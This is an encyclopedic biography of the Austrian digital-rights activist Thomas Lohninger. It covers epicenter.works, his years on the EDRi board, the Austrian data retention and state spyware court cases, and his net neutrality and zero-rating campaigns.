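# Thomas Lohninger: Austrian digital-rights activist

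## Career and posts

Thomas Lohninger is an Austrian digital-rights activist and former programmer who has run the Vienna association epicenter.works since 2014. From 2019 to 2024 he also sat on the board of European Digital Rights (EDRi), the Brussels umbrella association of digital-rights groups, mostly as vice-president. He became known for his work on data retention and net neutrality, and later took up digital identity and artificial intelligence. Data retention laws require telecoms companies to store records of everyone's communications, not just suspects', for possible police use. Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike, whatever its source, destination or content.

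### epicenter.works and EDRi

epicenter.works grew out of a student movement. According to the chronology that epicenter.works publishes of its own work, the group first presented itself in December 2009 in the main lecture hall of the University of Vienna, which protesting students were then occupying. In February 2010 it became a formal association, the Austrian Working Group on Data Retention, or AKVorrat for short. Its original target fell in 2014, when the EU's top court struck down the data retention directive and Austria's constitutional court followed. By then the group had taken on other causes, among them net neutrality, and it soon added anti-terror laws and police spyware. In December 2016 it dropped the old name for epicenter.works, to reflect the wider range of subjects. Since 2023 it has also owned a training company, epicenter.academy.

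epicenter.works' *Contact / Legal Notice* states that the association's purpose is to support democracy, fundamental rights and "informational self-determination", or people's control over data about themselves. The association is a non-profit. According to its *About Us* page, the full members elect a board, which appoints and supervises the management. Lohninger therefore answers to a board, and the papers the association publishes are not necessarily his own work.

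epicenter.works' *2025 Transparency Report* puts income for that year at EUR 830,752, with 51% from grants, 45% from donations and almost all the rest from fees for services. That is 19% more than the EUR 696,135 in its *Transparency Report 2024*. The association had 2,127 supporting members in 2025, but almost a third of that year's income came from one funder, Global Impact Ventures, which provided EUR 262,886. The Chaos Computer Club, the German hackers' association, gave EUR 41,000 in two payments, and EDRi gave EUR 12,500.

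Much of the group's work takes place outside Austria. In 2025 it counted 442 meetings with officials, politicians, allies and other interested parties, 285 of them international. The Chaos Computer Club's 2023 conference entry *epicenter.works & epicenter.academy* mentions a core team of nine people and says half of the group's work is at EU and UN level.

EDRi is older and celebrated its twentieth anniversary in 2023. Its purpose under the *Articles of Association of the European Digital Rights International Non-Profit Association* (2024) is to "promote, protect and uphold civil and human rights" in information and communication technology. It lobbies EU institutions, runs campaigns and coordinates its members' work. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 47 full members, with 12 affiliates and 9 observers who take part without a vote. Four of the members are Austrian, including epicenter.works.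 Foundations pay for at least part of the work. Stiftung Mercator and Civitates, for example, funded a scheme through which EDRi passed more than EUR 100,000 to member groups in 2025.

### From programming to activism

Most of the public record of Lohninger's early career comes from short biographies on conference and institutional websites, which he probably supplied. Those on the sites of epicenter.works, the Vienna University of Technology, the Chaos Computer Club and the magazine Tech Policy Press share whole sentences, including the remark that he was a programmer and anthropologist "in his former life", so they amount to a single source. The biographies that differ from this text are more useful, particularly the older ones.

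Stanford CIS's *Thomas Lohninger*, the profile at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, still gives his employer as the Working Group on Data Retention, so it predates the renaming of December 2016. It lists a degree in cultural and social anthropology, eight years as a system administrator and programmer, and a sideline since 2012 as a cyber security trainer. He had also made podcasts and radio shows. An undated profile, European Forum Alpbach's *Thomas Lohninger*, adds that the degree is a BA and that he holds the "golden emblem" of a technical college in Wiener Neustadt, a town south of Vienna.

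The earliest biographical note on Lohninger dates from October 2013, when he spoke at the Elevate festival in Graz. Elevate's *Thomas Lohninger* describes him as a software developer and a student of anthropology at the University of Vienna who was also an activist. He coordinated the community of the Open Knowledge Foundation Austria, which promotes open data, and taught practical data security to works councils on behalf of the trade union GPA-djp. He had also belonged to the core team behind the first demonstrations against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a treaty on enforcing copyright and trademarks that drew large protests across Europe in 2012. The festival's note is the only source for his part in those demonstrations. The later biographies, written when he had bigger campaigns to list, don't mention it.

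Elevate also dated his work at AKVorrat from 2011. Later biographies, including both versions of the epicenter.works team page, give 2010. Neither year is independently confirmed, as the association's own chronology first mentions him by name in June 2017, when he spoke as executive director at Deutsche Telekom's shareholders' meeting. Elevate's date, given in 2013, deserves slightly more weight because the note was written only two years after the events, and because 2010 is also the association's founding year, which a biographer could easily confuse with the year he joined. The two dates could both be right if he attended a few meetings in 2010 and took on real work in 2011, the year Austria passed its data retention law.

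Lohninger's activism became a paid job when he went to Brussels as a policy adviser at EDRi (Stanford's profile has "policy analyst") to work on the EU's net neutrality regulation. He was also among the leading figures in savetheinternet.eu, the campaign around that law. The biographies give no dates for the job, but he probably started in late 2013 or in 2014. The European Commission presented its proposal in September 2013, and Elevate's note from October 2013 does not mention EDRi. Stanford's profile, from 2016 at the latest, lists the job as a past one. The work may have overlapped with his first period as director in Vienna.

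Lohninger became director of epicenter.works in 2014, according to all the notes that date the post. But epicenter.works says it relied entirely on volunteers for its first five years, until early 2015, so either he began as an unpaid director or "five years" is a round number. The Stanford profile lists the post as his "current employment", so it had become a paid one within about two years. According to the same profile, he developed methods for assessing the combined effect of surveillance laws on fundamental rights. This matches a handbook for evaluating anti-terror laws, a project AKVorrat launched in January 2015.

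He still held the post in June 2026, when epicenter.works' *A Strong Team* listed him as executive director. He shares the running of the association with Tanja Mally, whom the page lists as managing director, responsible for fundraising and partnerships. An earlier version of the page, *A big team*, called them both managing directors, so the new titles may reflect a change in translation more than in rank.

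### The EDRi board

Lohninger returned to EDRi in 2019, this time as a board member. EDRi (2019) reported that its General Assembly, meeting in London that April, had elected three new board members and a new president, Anna Fielder, but did not name the three. A July 2022 copy of EDRi's *Board* page lists Lohninger as vice-president and as a board member since 2019. He became vice-president in 2020, according to Tech Policy Press' *Thomas Lohninger*, one of the biographies that he probably wrote himself, though nothing in EDRi's records contradicts that date. EDRi's *Annual Report* (2023) records that members re-elected him to the board in 2022.

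Lohninger stepped down from EDRi's board in summer 2024, according to EDRi's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and in September the remaining board appointed the German lawyer Jürgen Bering as an additional member. EDRi gave no reason for the departure. Board members may serve two three-year terms, so he left about a year before his second would have ended. His biographies are less clear about the date because organisers kept reusing old ones. European Forum Alpbach's *Thomas Lohninger*, for its 2024 conference, called him a board member in the headline and a former one in the text. TU Wien DIGHUM's *Thomas Lohninger* describes him as a current board member in the same sentence as appointments he took up in 2024. Chaos Computer Club's *Thomas Lohninger*, written for the club's congress in December 2025, describes him as a former board member.

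The board is EDRi's governing body, and the General Assembly grants it powers of management and administration. An executive director and the staff in Brussels do the day-to-day work. The board was more involved in the second half of 2025, when the executive director's post was vacant. Three managers ran the office and worked closely with the president and another board member, Alyna Smith, who has since become vice-president.

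Under the terms on EDRi's *Board* page, members sit as individuals and do not represent their employers. A member with a conflict of interest in a transaction must also stay out of the discussion and the vote, which matters when EDRi makes grants to groups like Lohninger's. The 2025 grant of EUR 12,500 came after he had left the board. EDRi does not describe separate duties for the vice-president, and its board page does not mention pay. Most members listed there have full-time jobs elsewhere, as he did, so the office was part-time and quite possibly unpaid.

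Lohninger was on EDRi's board as vice-president from 2019 to 2024, but that alone is not a reason to credit him with its positions from those years, which came from a network of dozens of groups and a professional policy staff. Some of his own actions are on record. In March 2023, for example, he spoke at EDRi's anniversary celebration and replied directly to a speech by Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the European Commission.

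### Fellowships

Lohninger has held two fellowships, both tied to net neutrality. He has been a non-residential fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society since at least 2016, and the June 2026 team page still lists the fellowship.

The other is a senior fellowship at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, for work on net neutrality in the EU. He had it by 2019, when re:publica's *Thomas Lohninger* mentioned it in the programme of that year's Berlin internet conference. It is doubtful whether he still has it. The 2025 edition of re:publica's *Thomas Lohninger* mentions it too, but the whole text is almost identical to the 2019 version, and epicenter.works leaves the fellowship out of its more up-to-date biography. The association's accounts for 2025 list EUR 25,728 from Mozilla, but this was support for the organisation and is not evidence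 that the personal fellowship continues.

### Digital identity

His newer appointments all concern digital identity, especially the eIDAS wallet, an app that member states must offer under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification. People would use it to prove their identity, or a single fact about themselves, to public offices and private companies. epicenter.works expects it to be used for doctor's visits, social media logins and public transport.

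Since 2024, Lohninger has chaired the governance working group of a United Nations initiative on safeguards for digital public infrastructure, which covers digital IDs, payment systems and online public administration. The initiative began under the UN's technology envoy and works on protections for the people who have to use these systems. The association's chronology lists him as chair of the whole initiative, but his own biography describes him as chair of the working group. The biography is the safer source on this point because people seldom understate their own titles.

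In Germany, he sits on a jury of SPRIN-D, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, for the national version of the wallet. He is also a member of the European Commission's Ad-Hoc Technical Advisory Group on eIDAS, which, judging by its name, gives technical advice but makes no decisions. The evidence for all three posts is his biography and his association's website, not documents from the bodies that appointed him. However, these are specific claims about public institutions, and he has repeated them to expert audiences who could easily check them.

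The appointments followed several years of criticism. In February 2022 epicenter.works published a detailed analysis of the Commission's plan for the wallet. It says this led to four invitations to the European Parliament and to amendments that substantially changed the law. Its opposition hardened in November 2023, when it joined more than 500 scientists and some 40 other organisations in warning that the compromise text lacked basic security measures and would undermine the security of web browsers. When the talks closed that month, it gave a mixed verdict, "the good, the bad & the ugly". It welcomed the law's protection against discrimination, which it believed would make it illegal to force people, in practice, to use a state digital ID.

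After the Parliament adopted the law in February 2024, the debate moved to the technical rules for implementing it in software. epicenter.works has repeatedly complained that these specifications omit safeguards the regulation promises. In August 2024 it wrote to the Commission and the member states that the technical framework contained surveillance tools that ignored or even contradicted the regulation. Member states pushed back against the Commission's draft that autumn. The association attributes this to its criticism, though governments had their own reasons to scrutinise a system they must build. In March 2026 it still listed five serious privacy problems, including mandatory biometrics and loopholes for large technology companies.

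Lohninger spoke about the wallet at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Addis Ababa in 2022, and about the dangers of badly designed digital IDs at the same forum in Japan a year later. In December 2023 he and Udbhav Tiwari spoke on the subject at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg, drawing on Kenya's and India's experience with digital public infrastructure. In these talks he objects to poor design, and he has not campaigned against digital identity as such. His seat on the Commission's advisory group is consistent with that position, although his own association accuses the Commission of breaking its promises on the same project.

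In October 2026, the home page of epicenter.works carried two articles opposing any requirement to show digital ID, one titled "Digitaler Ausweiszwang statt Kinderschutz" ("Compulsory digital ID instead of child protection").

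## Court cases on data retention and police surveillance

### The Data Retention Directive

The EU adopted the Data Retention Directive, AKVorrat's original target, in 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London. Telephone and internet companies had to keep records of who contacted whom, when and for how long, and of where a mobile phone was at the start of a call. They also had to store each customer's internet address and log-on and log-off times, and the senders and recipients of emails. They did not have to keep what people said or wrote.

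Member states could set a retention period of between six months and two years. They also decided which authorities could see the records and what counted as the "serious crime" that the directive was officially meant to fight. Austria chose the six-month minimum. It passed its version in 2011, after the EU Court of Justice had ruled against it for missing the deadline, and storage began on 1 April 2012. Prosecutors needed a judge's approval to see the records, but they could request them for any intentional offence that carried more than a year in prison, and sometimes less. In some situations, the police did not need a judge's approval to find out who had used an internet address or where an endangered person's phone was.

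Governments argued that investigators need records from before anyone was under suspicion. A wiretap captures only future calls, while stored records can show whom a bomber phoned in the weeks before an attack. Companies would otherwise delete these records once they no longer needed them for billing. AKVorrat objected to storing everyone's records in case a few proved useful.

### The mass complaint and the 2014 rulings

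AKVorrat filed its complaint with the Austrian Constitutional Court on 15 June 2012, on behalf of 11,139 people by its own count. Austrian law allows individuals to challenge a statute that affects them directly, and the data retention law affected anyone with a phone. The lawyer Ewald Scheucher represented the complainants, and Christof Tschohl, a legal scholar who worked with AKVorrat, was listed first. Michael Seitlinger, after whom the case is named, had filed separately with a different lawyer, and the state government of Carinthia had brought its own challenge. The EU court later counted 11,130 individual applicants, including Seitlinger.

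A national court cannot annul an EU directive, so in November 2012 the Constitutional Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the directive was compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Irish High Court had already referred similar questions in a case that the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland had started in 2006, and the EU court joined the two cases.

On 8 April 2014 it declared the directive invalid. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help. They also found that the directive left the core of the right to privacy intact, because it did not cover the content of communications. But taken together, the records could reveal a person's habits, movements and social circle, and people who knew of the storage might feel under constant surveillance. Interference this serious had to be limited to what was strictly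 necessary, and the court found that it was not:

- The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to crime, and made no exception for those bound by professional secrecy.
- It set no objective limits on access and did not require a court or independent body to approve requests first.
- It set the retention period without asking how useful each kind of record was.
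- It did not protect the data well enough against abuse, or require companies to keep it inside the EU.

The Austrian law remained in force after the directive was invalidated. The Constitutional Court struck it down on 27 June 2014, relying on Austria's own data protection law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges objected to the storage of nearly the whole population's records and to access rules that were not limited to serious crimes. They also refused to give parliament time to repair the law, so the duty to store data ended within days.

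Lohninger was a volunteer at AKVorrat when the complaint was filed and became its director only in the year of the rulings. The EU judgment names neither him nor the association. He may have helped recruit complainants or publicise the case, but Scheucher, Tschohl and the other parties' lawyers did the legal work.

Several European countries kept their own data retention laws after the 2014 judgment. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) the EU court ruled that these, too, could not require general and indiscriminate storage to fight crime, though they could target particular groups or places. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed governments to order general retention for a limited time when national security faces a serious and genuine threat, and to have internet addresses stored to fight serious crime. In 2024 the court also allowed the use of stored addresses against lesser offences, provided that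 companies keep them apart from other data that would expose a person's private life. The ban on storing everyone's call and location records to fight ordinary crime therefore remains, but internet addresses now have much less protection.

### The 2019 ruling on spyware and road cameras

Austria's next major surveillance case arose from the "security package" that the conservative ÖVP and the far-right FPÖ passed in 2018. It would have allowed investigators to secretly install spyware, known in Austria as the *Bundestrojaner* or state trojan, on a suspect's phone or computer. Services such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages on the sender's device, so investigators can't read them by tapping the line. Spyware copies the messages before encryption or after decryption. The package also gave the police access to road-camera data, including records from "section control" systems, which photograph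 every passing car to calculate its average speed.

On 11 December 2019 the Constitutional Court (VfGH) struck down both powers. The challenge came from Social Democrats (SPÖ) and liberals (NEOS) in the lower house, the National Council, and Social Democrats in the upper house, the Federal Council (VfGH, *Kfz-Kennzeichenerfassung und „Bundestrojaner“ verfassungswidrig*, 2019). A third of the members of either house can ask the court to review a federal law. An earlier application from the Federal Council had failed in June on a technicality, because it attacked the wording of the amending act (VfGH, 2019). The full judgment lists 21 applicants from the Federal Council, represented by Scheucher's law firm (VfGH, 2019). AKVorrat's lawyer from the data retention case was thus involved again, this time for a political party.

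The court did not rule out spyware altogether. Its English summary, VfGH (2019), accepts that reading encrypted messages and recording number plates may be suitable means of fighting crime and terrorism. But the judges called the spyware power a "grave encroachment on the right to privacy", as translated in The Express Tribune's *Austrian court strikes down 'Trojan horse' surveillance law* (2019). A person's use of a computer reveals thoughts, preferences and beliefs, and spyware also catches the messages of people who are not under investigation. The 2018 law already required a judge's approval and gave a role to a legal protection officer, who protects the interests of people who don't know they are under surveillance. The court also called for continuous supervision while spyware was running, by a court or an equally independent body with enough staff and technical means.

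Its objection to the road-camera powers was closer to the 2014 reasoning, because the police would have stored data on drivers who had given no cause for suspicion. In a debate recorded by the Nationalrat (2024), an MP called it bizarre that a government had tried this years after the court had rejected data retention. epicenter.works has since used the ruling to argue against facial recognition.

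epicenter.works was not a party to the case. Its contribution was a campaign that had begun three years earlier, when it submitted a statement on the first spyware bill. Kneidinger, Fachathaler and Lohninger (2024), in *State Trojan 2024*, a later statement for the association, recount what followed. The justice minister set up an expert group that had plenty of criminal lawyers but no technical specialists, and the second bill, in 2017, ignored the technical objections. It too failed, after criticism from thousands of people and many established institutions. On its campaign page epicenter.works wrote of these two bills that "we successfully fended off these plans", which takes rather more of the credit. The association did help to make computer security a central issue in the debate, and in an article that EDRi published a week after the ruling, it called this focus unique to Austria. Spyware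 needs a security flaw to get into a phone, and a flaw left open for the police is open to criminals too.

On 19 December, Lohninger and his colleague Alina Hanel explained the ruling to an international audience in *Austrian government’s hacking law ruled unconstitutional* (Lohninger, 2019). They listed three violations: of the right to private life, of the right to data protection and of the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. They described the number-plate recording as "indiscriminate". Their summary of the ruling is almost word for word the same as an epicenter.works text that Statewatch (2019), a civil liberties organisation, had quoted the day before, so the article is better evidence of the association's view than of any distinctive view of Lohninger's.

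### The 2025 law on messaging apps

The next attempt, a bill published in 2024, would have moved the spyware power from criminal investigation to intelligence work by giving it to the DSN, Austria's domestic intelligence service, to prevent attacks. Lohninger and his two co-authors rejected the bill. Their main technical argument was that a power to read only messages is a "legal fiction". To read messages in an app, spyware must first take over the phone's operating system, which also exposes photos, documents, location data and unsent drafts. It must also be able to download new code, or the next update of the phone or the app would disable it. Kneidinger and colleagues concluded that nobody could rule out misuse.

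They also had legal objections. Supervision still rested with the legal protection officer, without extra staff or expertise, and a single judge could approve an operation. The bill didn't require independent certification of the software or tamper-proof logs, and it lacked specific protection for lawyers and journalists. They pointed to another power in the same bill, monitoring unencrypted messages, as a less intrusive option, though it would help little against a suspect who uses Signal.

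A new coalition of ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS brought the plan back in 2025. On 8 July, 50 organisations from 16 countries urged MPs to reject it in an open letter, epicenter.works' *Offener Brief gegen den Bundestrojaner* (2025). The National Council passed it the next day by 105 votes to 71, and the Federal Council let it through on 17 July, according to Statewatch's *Austria legalises state spyware amidst strong opposition*. Two NEOS members voted against their party.

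The interior ministry's first argument was that criminals had moved to encrypted apps. In its magazine, the ministry argued that the police had never had a legal basis for reading such messages to prevent an attack, as opposed to solving a crime. Ministers also cited the plot against Taylor Swift's Vienna concerts in August 2024, which Austria learned of from the CIA. The interior minister, Gerhard Karner, told parliament that the power to read encrypted messages was necessary to stop terrorists. According to heise online's *Austria*, he quoted an investigator as saying that ordinary people's phones were "completely irrelevant".

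The law is narrower than the 2018 law. The DSN may use spyware only as a last resort, and only for counter-espionage or to prevent attacks on the constitutional order that carry a maximum sentence of at least ten years. Three judges of the Federal Administrative Court must approve each operation for up to three months at a time, although one judge is enough in an emergency. The legal protection officer checks the software before its first use, may inspect every message the DSN collects and can order deletions. Some press reports describe a limit of 30 operations a year, but the BMI says a higher number only obliges the minister to report to parliament.

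Several of these rules address complaints that Lohninger and his co-authors made about the 2024 bill. A panel now replaces the single judge in normal cases, the DSN must log every use, and lawyers and journalists have some protection. Computer Weekly's *Austrian government faces likely legal challenge over state spyware* (2025) attributes that protection to lobbying by civil society groups and opposition MPs, without singling out epicenter.works. But the legal protection officer still belongs to the interior ministry, and the DSN vets candidates for the job. This is probably the law's weakest point, given what the court demanded in 2019.

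In an interview with Computer Weekly, Lohninger repeated that the law permits access only to individual messages, but "technically speaking, you have to hack the whole smartphone". The BMI says the software must be able to monitor only what the judges have approved. They disagree about whether anyone can build such a program, which is hard to settle while the government keeps the product secret. Lohninger also objected to the state spending taxpayers' money on making devices less secure, and suggested that the DSN might target immigrants or climate activists. He said spyware would not have been needed in the case of the Swift plot, because American agents had infiltrated an unencrypted Telegram group. That is a fair reply to the government's best-known example, but it doesn't answer the broader argument about suspects who do use encryption.

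He promised to "try everything" to get the law before the Constitutional Court, and saw a "high likelihood" that opposition MPs would bring a joint challenge before 2027. The FPÖ and the Greens, neither of which has a third of the seats alone, applied together in early 2026, according to heise online's *State malware comes before the Constitutional Court of Austria*. Civil society groups had been in talks with both parties since the previous summer, but the applicants are again members of parliament. Their lawyer, Michael Rohregger, also represented the SPÖ and NEOS members in 2019, according to Auer (2026) in *Grün-Blau gegen Messenger-Überwachung*. The FPÖ, now a challenger, helped to pass the 2018 law, while the SPÖ and NEOS, which had that law struck down, are now in government. In a January debate in the Nationalrat (2026), a speaker pointed out that Jörg Leichtfried, the state secretary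 defending the new law, had signed the earlier challenge.

At the public hearing on 22 June 2026, Rohregger accepted the law's aim but argued that little of substance had changed since 2019. Sylvia Mayer, head of the DSN, replied that suspects now communicate almost entirely through messaging apps and that workable technical solutions exist. The judges did not always seem satisfied with the government's answers, according to Kurier's *Kommt Messenger-Überwachung?* (2026).

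The government has not waited for the ruling. In November Leichtfried announced that the system would be ready by the end of March 2027, but would not name the software. In a press release, *Zadić/Zorba* (2026), the Greens demanded a halt to the purchase until the court decides, and accused the government of breaking a promise to introduce tougher penalties for misuse first. On 27 November the court put the case on its agenda for the following three weeks, according to the VfGH's *Vorschau Dezember 2026* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

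## The campaign for net neutrality

*The Net Neutrality Situation in the EU* (Lohninger, Gollatz and colleagues, 2019) describes a chat app developer's complaint to Belgium's telecoms regulator about Proximus, the country's largest mobile operator. Proximus was zero-rating WhatsApp, which meant that its customers could use WhatsApp without touching their monthly data allowance, while messages sent through the developer's app counted against it. The developer saw no way to compete on those terms. The regulator dismissed the complaint, relying on a statement from Proximus that customers could also choose another app and that it picked the apps it thought they preferred. Like the cruder practices of slowing or blocking a rival service, zero-rating lets the company that owns the connection help decide which services succeed.

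### The regulation, 2013 to 2015

Lohninger's best-known campaign, savetheinternet.eu, aimed to make EU law prohibit such practices. It began in 2013 with an attempt to change the law itself, although people tend to date it to 2016, when half a million comments went to the regulators.

On 11 September 2013 Neelie Kroes, then the EU's digital commissioner, proposed the Telecom Single Market regulation. The campaigners worried most about "specialised services", such as live television from an internet provider, which run alongside the ordinary internet with guaranteed quality. They feared that providers would use the label to sell fast lanes to ordinary websites and apps.

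Seven groups, including EDRi, launched the campaign at the Chaos Communication Congress on 27 December 2013, according to SaveTheInternet.eu's *Internet wins* (2016). *Internet wins* does not list AKVorrat as a founder, but volunteers from Vienna built the first website without a budget, according to epicenter.works. Lohninger may well have been one of them.

The website let visitors send a fax to a member of the European Parliament with a few clicks. Unlike an easily deleted email, each fax was printed in the member's office. Visitors sent more than 40,000 faxes, most of them shortly before the May 2014 elections. The campaign also analysed the committee reports and every amendment. Parliament then voted by a large majority to rewrite the proposal, and epicenter.works considered the result genuine net neutrality.

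The governments of the member states undid part of this. Negotiating in private, they cut 60% of the bill, leaving only net neutrality and mobile roaming charges. Abolishing roaming charges was popular, and many MEPs did not want to risk it for clearer rules on net neutrality. In June 2015 the negotiators agreed on a vague text. The campaign drafted amendments on four unclear points and found MEPs to table them. On 27 October the amendments fell short of the required absolute majority, and Parliament adopted the law as it stood. Regulation 2015/2120 requires providers to treat all traffic equally, allows "reasonable traffic management" and does not mention zero-rating by name.

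Lohninger worked on the regulation in Brussels as EDRi's policy adviser. His Stanford CIS profile, which he probably supplied, says that he coordinated the civil society efforts together with the campaign. An outside article excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Open Internet Advocates Claim Victory in Europe Net Neutrality Fight* broadly supports this, calling him an activist who "helped spearhead" savetheinternet.eu. But the coalition eventually grew to 32 organisations from 14 countries, and its own histories credit groups rather than individuals, so it is hard to say which analyses or amendments were his.

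### BEREC's guidelines, 2016

BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, had until 30 August 2016 to resolve the law's ambiguities in guidelines for applying it. The guidelines are not binding, but national regulators must take "utmost account" of them. BEREC met interest groups in December 2015, and several members of the coalition gave evidence. EDRi (2016) reported that the campaign opened its own consultation in April 2016, before there was a draft to comment on, because it considered the official one flawed. Visitors to the website filled in a simple questionnaire based on the campaign's legal analysis and sent their answers to the regulators.

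BEREC published its draft on 6 June and gave the public six weeks to respond. EDRi called the draft "an impressive piece of work" but wanted changes on zero-rating, specialised services and traffic management. More than 7,000 websites displayed a slow-loading icon in protest, and activists carried the first 100,000 comments to BEREC's office in Riga. "You can't ignore half a million people," Lohninger said after the deadline, in epicenter.works' *Over 500,000 comments to EU regulators* (2016).

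BEREC's consultation on net neutrality drew 481,547 responses, while no earlier BEREC consultation had drawn more than a hundred. Almost three quarters arrived in the final week, at up to 640 a minute, according to the weekly totals BEREC's chair presented in *Net Neutrality Guidelines press conference* (Eschweiler, 2016). epicenter.works says that 510,385 comments went out through the campaign and that 481,547 of them arrived in time. The second figure can't be quite right, because it is BEREC's total for everyone who responded, including telecoms companies. Other groups were also recruiting respondents. OpenMedia (2016) counted 36,000 of its own supporters, and Avaaz (2016) circulated a form letter. Form letters and questionnaires show a regulator how many people care about an issue, but they contain few new arguments.

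The campaign got much of what it wanted on specialised services. The final guidelines allow such a service only if it really needs its special quality, does not degrade ordinary internet access and does not substitute for it. BEREC also narrowed an exception for television that shares a line with internet access. But it deleted a requirement for "strict admission control" and added a footnote confirming that specialised services could use 5G network slicing, which divides one mobile network into several virtual ones.

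The result on traffic management was mixed for epicenter.works. BEREC made clear that a provider can be acting on commercial considerations even if it doesn't explicitly charge for a category of traffic, which closed a possible loophole. But providers may still treat categories of traffic differently if those categories have different technical needs, whereas epicenter.works wanted providers to ignore the type of application altogether.

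The campaign did not get the ban on zero-rating it wanted. The guidelines prohibit offers that block everything except the favoured app once the data allowance is used up, but leave national regulators to assess most other offers case by case. Based on a preliminary reading, Lohninger nevertheless called the guidelines "a triumph for the European digital rights movement".

The half a million comments probably didn't change the text much. BEREC (2016) changed about a quarter of the paragraphs, but many of the changes were clarifications, and several loosened the rules. It also noted that the responses often conflicted, and took this as a sign that its first draft had mostly struck the right balance. The comments probably did more to protect the draft than to improve it. That summer the telecoms industry was offering to invest in 5G in return for weaker rules, and regulators who had just heard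 from so many people would have found that offer harder to accept.

The campaign's earlier and quieter work may have mattered more. A critic quoted by Stanford CIS complained that ideas Parliament had rejected in 2015 had "suspiciously found their way" into BEREC's text, and linked this to lobbying by savetheinternet.eu and the Stanford law professor Barbara van Schewick. If the critic was right, the campaigners had won several of their points before the public consultation began. epicenter.works, which visited most national regulators, also believes its factual arguments made the difference. Both sides had reasons to exaggerate the campaign's influence, but the timing fits their account.

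### The zero-rating study

In January 2019 Lohninger and six colleagues at epicenter.works published a study of how regulators had applied the new rules. They had searched the websites of 225 mobile operators between July and November 2018 and found 186 offers that zero-rated certain apps or sold separate data for them. Among EU countries, only Bulgaria and Finland had none. One Portuguese operator charged as little as 1/77 of its normal data price for data used by favoured apps.

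In 124 of the offers, the operator alone decided which apps to include. The other 62 were nominally open to any suitable service. The team tested this by writing to 18 contact points in the name of an invented small company that wanted to join. Eight replied within a month. Only three of the twenty most frequently zero-rated apps came from the European Economic Area, which supports the argument that the practice favours large American companies, though the twenty were already popular.

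The study also compared mobile data prices in countries with and without zero-rating. Lohninger and colleagues took the European Commission's figures for the cheapest offer in each of 15 categories of mobile plan, in 30 countries, and calculated the yearly change in prices. They then used a regression to estimate the average change across countries, grouped by whether zero-rating had been on the market in the two years up to the start of the price comparison. They repeated the analysis a year later.

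| Zero-rating in the country | Price change 2015–16 | Price change 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|
| In neither year | −8% | −10% |
| In both years | +2% | −14% (difference not significant) |
| Newly introduced | One country only | +1% |
| Withdrawn | −10% (not significant) | One country only |

In the first comparison, prices rose slightly where zero-rating was established and fell where it was absent. In the second, prices in countries with established zero-rating fell at least as fast as elsewhere, and the result unfavourable to zero-rating came from the five countries that had just introduced it. That result is fragile, because the second comparison produced no significant results until the team removed Finland, where a change to a single offer had distorted the figures.

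Even a stable pattern would not have shown that zero-rating raises prices. High prices could instead lead operators to offer zero-rating, because free WhatsApp is worth most to customers where data is expensive. Lohninger and colleagues mention this possibility. Weak competition between operators could also produce both high prices and zero-rating, and the regression did not control for it. The 450 observations came from only 30 countries, and prices within a country tend to move together. Lohninger and colleagues mostly write that zero-rating "coincides" with worse prices, but EDRi dropped this caution when it reported that such offers "cost consumers more".

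Austria's telecoms regulator, RTR, tested the idea with better data. Király, Schwarz and Zulehner (2019), in *Zero-Rating in the EU*, examined more than 11,000 tariffs from 53 operators in 15 countries between 2015 and 2018, controlling for differences between operators and changes over time. They found that zero-rating had no systematic effect on prices or data allowances. Tariffs that zero-rated only social media and chat apps tended to offer more data at a lower price per gigabyte, while those that zero-rated only video or music tended to do the opposite. This evidence is stronger than the epicenter.works regression and greatly weakens the price argument. It does not address the Belgian developer's complaint, because zero-rating can shut out a new app even when customers get cheap data. Király and colleagues say they did not study the market for apps.

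### The EU court's rulings

The study's legal argument did better. Lohninger and colleagues wrote that charging different prices for data from different apps was itself unequal "treatment of traffic", which the regulation forbids. BEREC disagreed, and national regulators had not banned any offer because of its pricing. The Bundesnetzagentur (2017), Germany's regulator, had told Deutsche Telekom to stop slowing video in its StreamOn package but let the zero-rating continue.

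In *Telenor Magyarország* (2020), the EU Court of Justice ruled against packages that kept chosen apps running after the data allowance was used up while blocking or slowing the rest. On 2 September 2021, in three cases about StreamOn and a similar Vodafone product, it ruled that exempting partner apps from the allowance for commercial reasons breaches the duty of equal treatment, whatever happens once the allowance runs out. This was close to the position epicenter.works had taken in 2019. The group's *Response to BEREC consultation on zero-rating and CJEU decisions* (2021), which 13 organisations supported, called for new guidelines. In April 2022 the German regulator ordered both companies to withdraw the products, and in June BEREC revised its guidelines to reflect the judgments.

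epicenter.works (2026) says that data allowances in Germany rose sharply after the ban at no extra cost. The ban may have helped, but allowances had also grown in most of the countries that Király and colleagues studied, while zero-rating was spreading.

### The complaint against Deutsche Telekom

Lohninger's current dispute with Deutsche Telekom concerns the points where the company's network connects to others. A video travels from the broadcaster's network into Telekom's before it reaches a Telekom customer. Networks usually exchange such traffic without payment, an arrangement called settlement-free peering. If the connection between two networks is too small for evening traffic, the video stutters, even if the customer's own line is fast.

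On 28 April 2025, epicenter.works, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (a German civil liberties group), the federation of German consumer organisations and van Schewick filed a complaint with the Bundesnetzagentur (van Schewick 2025, *No Two-Tier Internet*). They accuse Telekom of deliberately keeping these connections too small so that it can charge online services to bypass the congestion. Their campaign is called Netzbremse ("network brake"), and its website includes a speed test for customers.

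Lohninger took the complaint to Telekom's shareholders' meeting in 2026, where he spoke on behalf of an association of critical shareholders. epicenter.works argues that Telekom is charging twice, because its customers have already paid for access to the whole internet. It cites a 2021 survey in which 99.9996% of peering agreements were free of charge. This shows that paid peering is unusual, but the survey counts agreements rather than traffic, and one contract with a very large network can matter more than thousands of small ones. The association also says that students could not reach some German research networks during the pandemic because Telekom wanted more money, and that affected companies are afraid to speak publicly. CISPE (2025), an association of European cloud providers, said the complaint matched grievances it had heard from several providers over the past decade.

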